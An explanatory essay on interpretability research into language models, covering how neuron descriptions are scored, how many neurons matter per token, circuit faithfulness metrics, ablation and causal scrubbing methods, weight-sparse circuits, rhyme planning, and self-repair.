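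$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x).$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the model's running total. A description can therefore be about when $a$ is large or what the fixed vector does.

Tigges and colleagues began with three reasons short descriptions of neurons might fail. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, their strong activations might be too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. They report evidence against all three.

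They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

This rise is small but not negligible. A model with a loss of 2.0 would go to about 2.06, which is like training with a third of the compute under the illustrative scaling law from the discussion of effective compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single SAE usually hurt performance much more.

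But this experiment uses no descriptions. The 320 neurons keep their real values, so the result indicates how many neurons someone would have to describe to cover most of one prediction. The 92.2% is a different measure from the essay's 90%, which comes from another model and concerns the number of jobs a neuron has.

To find those jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for almost all of their causal effect, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Grouping by what the model does with a neuron is better than grouping by what the texts have in common, because it leaves less room for inventing a connection.

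AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. As the mountain example suggests, random text is an easy comparison. The score is also weak evidence of how well the description would work on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its flags will be wrong.

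**Simulation.** Here Tigges and colleagues went beyond correlation and measured the effect on the model. They ablated a neuron, substituted activations that the judge had simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. If $D$ stands for damage, the score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{best}}},$$

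where $D_{\text{best}}$ is the damage that remains after the best restoration possible. The result was 73%. In effect this is the hardest of the three tests, applied to one neuron at a time, and "mountains" would fail it.

The 73% figure has two important qualifications. It is a share of the damage that the best restoration could undo, which may be less than the total. If the best restoration could undo only 80% of the damage, recovering 73% of that would undo 58% of the total. The score also covers only "high-activation regimes", which Tigges and colleagues define as values above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where they find that neurons have most of their influence. This leaves out about 94% of tokens. The neuron may matter little on those tokens, but a judge could still do harm by predicting a strong activation where there is none.

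**Input synthesis.** A model also used the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a label that only happened to correlate with a neuron's real trigger would be a poor guide to writing such a text. The result shows that the described kind of text activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other kinds do too.

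One neuron in the paper is active on text about Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would easily pass input synthesis. It would also score almost as well in detection as a description that included tornadoes, since few of the activating passages would be about tornadoes. Omitting tornadoes is fine for most purposes, but not for ruling out rare hidden failures.

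All these scores also depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praises the work but wants it repeated on text unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also suggests a simple baseline, which is whether people learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Detection scores don't test this, and someone who can see that a text is about Denver learns little more from knowing that the Colorado neuron is active.

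### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9% result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous account on the forum LessWrong, extended the measurement to 23 open models. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every MLP neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

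The share fell with size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, it went from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
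| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share of important neurons supports Goodfire's view that most neurons are unimportant on any given token. But a person who wants to explain a prediction has to deal with the number of important neurons. At ten words per description, describing 286,000 neurons would take nearly three million words for a single token.

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% of neurons that Goodfire kept is a flattering figure. Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of those that are active on a token, although ranking all of them together reduces the number needed to 12%. Even 12% is well below the 21.5% of the largest Gemma 3, so the model Goodfire chose may be sparser than most.

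Another problem is that an expert's neurons can look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router's grouping. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and nobody has yet run the check there.

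None of this contradicts the claim that a neuron has one main function, because a neuron can have a clear meaning even if it is one of 286,000. In a separate labeling study, inneratom-ai plans to test that claim.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Detection and simulation both concern what makes a neuron active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the running total. Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellowship program.

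They read these vectors with the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July. The J-lens estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer would affect the model's later output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to turn a vector into a list of the words it promotes.

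One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated topics, but in both prompts it pushes the model's output toward "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

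Shone and Dunlap report three main findings:

- In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.
- When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

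The first finding independently supports Cammarata's view, and the "John" neuron suggests that some earlier descriptions scored low because they covered what activates a neuron rather than how it affects the output. The input side still matters, because predicting what the model will do on a new text requires knowing when the neuron will be active, and "adds John" doesn't specify that.

The J-lens expresses everything as words, so it could miss a second function that no word describes, such as adjusting how a later attention layer works. It can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions corrupt the average and built an improved version that mostly discards them.

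In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tried using neurons without further training. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results are useful and don't require describing the rest of the network.

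### 90% and 0.01%

Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts has nonetheless defended the field against skeptics. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who works on predicting what networks do from their weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

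These replies date from October, before the companion paper came out. Potts's objection has lost some force since then, because a description that recovers 73% of the restorable damage is more than a hunch. Hilton's has lost much less. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have one main job, while Hilton's 0.01% is the share of the model's workings that anyone understands. A person could know the main job of every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a proof or decides to refuse a request. Hilton's number is best treated as an order of magnitude at most, since nobody has a way to measure that share.

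According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata has conceded that some people have taken his claims too far, that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Why the scores don't add up

Combinations are the main reason that a high average score for single neurons can coexist with a poor explanation of the model.

In one MLP layer, the output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its fixed vector. If $\hat a_i$ is the simulated activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector, replacing all the neurons at once produces an error of

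$$\sum_i (\hat a_i - a_i)\,w_i.$$

If the errors are independent and the neurons' vectors point in unrelated directions, the total error grows at the same rate as the signal, so a layer of thousands of neurons has about the same proportional error as a typical neuron. The proportional error can be larger if the errors are related. For example, a judge that puts "mountains" one token too late will probably make the same mistake on every neuron involved in naming mountains, and these errors will reinforce each other.

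Wrong predictions about inactive neurons are a bigger danger. In Goodfire's model, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts matter most on a given token, and the other 3,776 should be inactive. If the judge wrongly predicted a strong activation for just 5% of those, it would add about 190 false signals to the 320 real ones. Testing one neuron at a time, on the tokens where it is strongly active, would not reveal these errors.

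Later layers then have to work from the distorted result, so the errors compound, as they did with the cross-layer transcoders.

Replacing a single neuron with a simulation is also an easy test, because thousands of other neurons still supply correct values, and some of them carry nearly the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually still gets a fact right until many neurons change. Recovering 73% of the small damage from losing one neuron therefore doesn't imply that the model would keep 73% of its ability if every neuron were simulated.

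Even perfect descriptions of neurons would leave the attention layers unexplained. And a description such as "active when the user seems to be lying" identifies the result of a computation but doesn't explain how the model computed it. Explaining that requires tracing the neuron back through the ones that drive it, as Tigges and colleagues do for individual neurons. There is some reason to think this can work on a larger scale. According to inneratom-ai, the research organization Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

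The most informative next experiment would be to repeat EleutherAI's test with Goodfire's descriptions, first simulating all the neurons in one layer together, then all those in several layers. The earlier attempt did no better than substituting zeros, so even a modest score would be a clear advance.

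## Whether interventions have the effects an explanation predicts

A circuit is a claim about how neurons work together, which descriptions of single neurons leave out. Researchers test the claim by intervening on the model.

### What a circuit should satisfy

Suppose a model has to repeat a name, and two attention heads, A and B, each copy the name to the output. Either head alone is enough. Someone who has noticed only A proposes that A is the whole circuit.

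- The circuit is sufficient, because the model still produces the name when researchers ablate everything else.
- It isn't necessary, because B does the job when they ablate A.
- It isn't complete. A complete circuit includes everything that contributes to the behavior, backups like B among them.
- It is minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous. Adding a third head that does nothing would leave it sufficient but not minimal.

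Backups make minimality hard to test. In the complete circuit of A and B, removing either head alone changes nothing because the other backs it up, so both look unnecessary. To test a component fairly, researchers have to remove its backups first and then measure whether removing the component has an effect.

In practice these properties are matters of degree. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common way of scoring them. Let $m(X)$ be the model's performance when only the parts in $X$ work normally and everything else stays at its average value. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$,

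$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a sufficiency of 1 and a remainder of 0, meaning that none of the behavior remains when the circuit is removed. Papers usually call these scores "faithfulness" and "completeness". The name "faithfulness" can be misleading, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output without computing it the way the model does.

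A circuit can be sufficient for a model's prediction without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. In 14 cases, the circuit alone kept at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to the next word. But ablating the circuit reduced that probability by a factor of five or more in only 11 cases. In some of the other five, much of the probability survived because redundant pathways supported the same word. A researcher who checked only sufficiency would have missed those pathways. By comparison, ablating 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

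### Four ways to replace an activation

All these tests replace a component's real activation with something else. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 inside strings that open with a double quotation mark and 4 inside strings that open with a single one. The two kinds of string are equally common, and the current string opened with a double mark.

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
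|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the model need this neuron to output anything? |
| Mean ablation | 5 | Does it matter that the neuron's value varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | 4 or 6, from a random other string | Does the behavior depend on what the neuron carries about this input? |
| Activation patching | 4, from the same string with a single mark | Does the neuron carry the difference between these two prompts? |

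Zero ablation can do damage even if the quotation mark is irrelevant to the task, because later layers may rely on a value of around 5. Mean ablation avoids this, but it sets the neuron to 5, a value the neuron never has. Resampling uses only values the neuron actually takes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the nonprofit AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling on the grounds that "this component doesn't matter" usually means that the component carries no relevant information, rather than that the model would run just as well without it. Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same circuit depending on which method they use.

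Patching is best for locating a specific effect. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 9B finishes a couplet whose first line ends in "brick". Normally it prefers an ending with "every trick". When they added a vector that shifts the rhyme toward "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain". They compared the model's raw scores for the first words of these two endings. The score for "sun" minus the score for "every" was −2.6 normally and 5.48 with the vector. They then removed the vector and patched in only the outputs that two attention heads had produced under it, which gave 4.61. The two heads therefore account for

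$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. Over four couplets the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

Patching can't detect anything that is the same in both prompts. In one Python task, Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models had to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found good scores much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits it produced were unsatisfying.

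### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the rest of the model matters, but not whether the parts inside the circuit represent what the researcher thinks they do. Causal scrubbing tests both by replacing activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't affect the model's behavior.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small network that receives three numbers and outputs True or False. Units A, B and C read the numbers and feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is a graph:

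$$x_1 \to A \to D \leftarrow B \leftarrow x_2.$$

A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. C and the third number don't matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is True, a researcher works backward from the output:

1. D should carry only the answer True, so any input with that answer is equivalent. The researcher picks one at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
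2. For (8, 0, 4), A should carry "yes" and B should carry "no". The researcher picks a random input with a "yes" for A, such as (4, 1, 9), and another with a "no" for B, such as (2, 3, 6).
3. A should use only the first number. The researcher keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from a random input, so that A receives (4, 7, 2). In the same way, B keeps its 3 and receives (9, 3, 1). C receives a completely random input.
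4. The researcher runs A, B and C on these separate inputs, passes their activations to D, and compares D's output with True.
5. After many repetitions with different starting inputs, the researcher averages the loss.

By step 4, no unit receives the original numbers. If the hypothesis is correct, D still outputs True because it still gets a "yes" and a "no". The score works like loss recovered, except that 0% is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled, rather than the loss with zeros.

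Suppose the hypothesis is wrong about A, which in fact responds only if the first and third numbers are both greater than 3. Ablating C and running the network on (5, 6, 7) won't reveal the error, because A and B still receive the real input and D correctly outputs True. Under causal scrubbing, A receives (4, 7, 2) and doesn't respond, because 2 is too small. B doesn't respond either, so D outputs False and the loss rises.

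The test is hard to pass even when the model is tiny. Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to its explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. Versions that only partly specified how the heads do this preserved 84% and 88% of the model's performance, while the most detailed version preserved 72%. More detailed explanations score lower because they permit more replacements, and here a single prediction could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

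They also tested a popular account of induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after seeing "A B" earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. In the simple account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token marked "A", which is B, and copies it. In a two-layer model, this explanation preserved only 35% of performance. The score rose to 86% when they let the later head match three consecutive tokens and made a few other additions. This is a good use of a strict test, because the low score exposed a gap in an account many people believed.

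A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing can't determine which of them a component detects.

### From 26 attention heads to 12 nodes

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

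Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The classes include "name movers", which promote the right name, and "S-inhibition heads", which suppress the repeated one. They kept the circuit's heads, replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, and judged the circuit by sufficiency, completeness and minimality. The results supported the circuit but pointed to gaps in it.

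One gap is that the circuit includes no MLP layers. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights from GPT-2 and left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place. The name movers then promoted the wrong name, and the model was right on only 17.7% of prompts. The same heads can therefore produce the opposite behavior, depending on components that the explanation leaves out. The circuit also got mediocre results under causal scrubbing, according to Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the circuit and the test.

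Circuits are far smaller in the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained. After each ordinary weight update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense and gradually becomes sparse, usually over the first half of training. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

In each of their 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In the variable-tracking task, for example, the right choice is ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. To find the circuit, they give every node an on-off switch and search for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the running total. The usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right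 continuation.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit, which counts a list's nesting depth to close it with the right number of brackets, has 7 nodes and 4 connections. By comparison, the GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total.

The ablation test is also somewhat stricter than the 2022 test. Wang and colleagues replaced each discarded component's activation with its average over prompts for the same task. These averages retain whatever the prompts have in common, such as that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information itself. Gao and colleagues use averages over the whole training text. Their circuits still perform the tasks, and the full models do much worse when the circuits are removed.

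But these circuits are less self-contained than the small numbers make them seem. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The corresponding total for the bracket circuit is 283. Gao and colleagues also simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing components they judged redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The parts they left out include 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with another 1,217 connections.

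The comparison with GPT-2 is also lopsided, because Gao and colleagues built their models to be interpretable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a downside that his team accepts to get clean circuits. Building models this way sacrifices a lot of capability. The models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than a dense model, and at a fixed size, leaving fewer weights nonzero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models do better on both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

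Making an ordinary model sparse after training may not solve this problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning the weights of trained image models made their circuits slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes in the main comparison. Part of the increase may be an artifact, since pruned models tolerate mean ablation less well, but the results showed no sign of a sixteenfold reduction in circuit size.

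### Do the sparse circuits survive closer tests?

Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. The researchers tried reducing each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. Causal scrubbing also requires that discarded nodes be free to take any value they have on ordinary text, and early results suggested that this is much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

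They do defend mean ablation. Unusual values can affect the result only if the circuit depends on the discarded nodes, and they argue that the values should then usually hurt performance. So a circuit that does well despite unusual values is probably better than its measured performance.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such circuits show how the model works. Drori trained similar models on short stories and largely replicated the main finding, with sparse models having smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks and a weaker result on the third. He then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task,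 choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search had evidently assembled a circuit for it out of parts that do other things.

Another of his experiments, on a real task, found small circuits that were accurate on the data used to find them but implemented the wrong rule. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with the pronoun for the first person, here "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, where "match the first name" and "do the opposite of the second name" give the same answer. The full model must mostly use the first rule, because it still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss scored close to zero on same-gender prompts.

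Drori used zero ablation. He thinks mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. His results are evidence against the search procedure, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues also used patching to check their descriptions of the nodes in the three circuits they examined by hand. Drori's automated searches did not include this check. Those three circuits deserve more confidence than the average circuit size over all 20 tasks.

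*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tries to explain individual weights over the full range of training text, instead of searching for circuits on narrow tasks. One weight can have different functions in different circuits, so a description that fits on one task may be wrong elsewhere. Explaining weights across all of this text is closer to understanding a model than explaining 20 chosen behaviors is, but knowing what each weight does still does not explain how the weights combine.

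### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can't retrain a commercial model to be sparse, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on features from a replacement model. In their most striking case, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph suggested that the model planned the line, choosing the rhyme first and writing the rest to fit. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and they in turn promoted both the comparison that begins with "like" and the word "rabbit" at the end of the line.

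If the model improvises, changing the "rabbit" features at the line break should have little effect. If it plans, the change should affect both the last word and the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", taken from another poem, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

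They then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line leads naturally to "green," which would not have happened if the intervention had only made that word more likely.

This is strong evidence that the model can plan, and the random sample makes it stronger than a few chosen examples would be. It is weaker evidence about how often the model plans. Only about half the poems showed features for planned words, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model was improvising. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the analysis also doesn't explain how the plan gets from the line break to the later words.

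Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but several groups have looked for the same thing in open models. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without using a transcoder, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes.

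They added the vector to the last word of the first line, so it might have changed only the sound to be rhymed, without the model planning the second line ahead. To check this, they deleted the first line and the final rhyme word, and had the model fill in the last word again from what remained of the second line. It picked the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were already leading to it.

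Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that it did not work in four smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters). Interventions on rhyme features worked only right before the rhyme word, as we would expect if the models were improvising. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word came first in the line instead of last in 703 of 720 samples. Replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

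Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the result extends, not as a refutation. He found his features by searching for ones that promote rhyme words, so he could have missed a plan in some other form. The final experiment avoids this problem because it didn't use features. It rules out a large effect at the line break but doesn't test for a plan stored on the last word, where Maar and colleagues found one.

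Model size seems to explain part of the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models planned better in simple cases, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The line-break mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore looks real but not universal, and someone who read only the original paper could easily have concluded that language models in general write verse this way.

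### Recalling a fact in two steps

The Dallas circuit is a simpler case. Lindsey and colleagues tested the path for the state and the path for "capital" separately:

| Intervention | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" doesn't | As predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, "Texas" doesn't | As predicted |
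| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | The model names something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The first two rows are the most informative because each intervention weakened a different path, and only the path the explanation predicted. An intervention that merely damaged the model would have weakened both.

This study tested one prompt and a few substitutes for Texas and, unlike the poem study, has no success rate over a random sample. Some substitutes that are not U.S. states worked only when the researchers added their features more strongly. The researchers suggest this is because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

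The main open question is how much the model relies on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The swap shows that the Texas step can override the shortcut, but not how much each contributes when nobody intervenes. Even the shortcut's existence is uncertain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network, with a known mechanism, where transcoders of this type represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections. If that happened here, part of the apparent shortcut could be the two-step path. This kind of error hides steps, so it doesn't cast doubt on the Texas step, which the interventions support independently.

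Both case studies test particular causal links in a diagram. Neither tests sufficiency, because the rest of the model was still running, and neither is nearly as thorough a test as causal scrubbing.

### Gao's case for ever stricter tests

Leo Gao, a leading proponent of ambitious interpretability, concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of. EleutherAI's attempt to run a layer on written descriptions is an example. He argues that researchers can use weaker tests, improve until they do well, and then move on to stricter ones. He counts each move as progress. He points out that nobody can define general intelligence precisely either, yet AI capabilities have progressed very fast despite imperfect benchmarks.

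Gao also sees an incentive problem. A circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test, so few people want to do the work. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigor.

This is a good rule for judging individual results. A 12-node circuit that survives averaging over all training text is worth more than one that survives only averaging over its own task. Under this rule, Goodfire's descriptions of neurons also count as progress, because Goodfire tested them by substitution as well as detection.

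The argument is less convincing as a reading of the field's history. Between 2022 and 2025 the ablation test became stricter and the circuits became smaller, but researchers also switched from an ordinary model to one trained for readability. The improvement could come mostly from the model. To separate the model's contribution from progress in interpretability, someone would have to raise the score for the same behavior in the same ordinary model. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is an obvious candidate, because the existing explanation has a known gap in the MLP layers and a mediocre causal scrubbing result.

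Progress on a stricter test also counts for less if researchers search for circuits by optimizing for that test. Drori's wrong-rule circuits did well on the measure the search optimized but failed on prompts the search hadn't used. A result should therefore pass at least one test that researchers didn't use to find it.

Shlegeris looked at similarly low scores and drew the opposite conclusion. He still considers causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but thinks its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and he doesn't expect anyone to. He would rather judge work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task. He has also admitted that he was unsure how to interpret partial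 scores. An explanation that preserves half of a model's performance might be mostly right with some details missing, or basically wrong.

Shlegeris's doubt about partial scores is a problem for Gao's argument, which depends on them. Moving to a stricter test shows that the explanations have improved, but not how many stricter tests remain before they could rule out a hidden failure. So far the evidence of improvement under strict tests comes from small models, most of them built or chosen because they are easy to study. It supports Gao's claim that understanding of small models is growing, but gives little indication of whether the same approach would work on a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the best interventions still test a few arrows at a time.

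## How a wrong explanation can pass intervention tests

An explanation may be wrong even if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. The result also depends on factors such as how the researchers remove a component.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict that John gives the drink to Mary. Wang and colleagues had scored this circuit by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. Under mean ablation, the circuit kept 87% of the gap.

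Anyone who runs such a test has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only particular connections
- what value to substitute
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

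The score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. The circuit's output then favored the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so the circuit must leave out something that normally pushes the other way. This result is awkward for Wang and colleagues because they had described their circuit as a set of connections, so the new test fits their claim better than the original one did. Resampling lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token.

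The score also depends on whether you average the gaps before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's gap is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which can hide that a circuit doesn't match the model on any single prompt. On the real data, the scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

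One reply is that different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its workings are known. At each position, it computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are right, and researchers have to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

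This reply justifies only choices that correspond to a difference in the claim. It doesn't justify testing whole components when the claim is about connections, or reporting an average that fits none of the prompts.

### When the rest of the network compensates

In the earlier example, both attention heads were already copying the name. A component can also change what it does after another is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred token, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation should lower the score by at least the direct effect, since later layers also lose that layer's output as input. For most prompts and layers, the score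 fell by less. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same pattern for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

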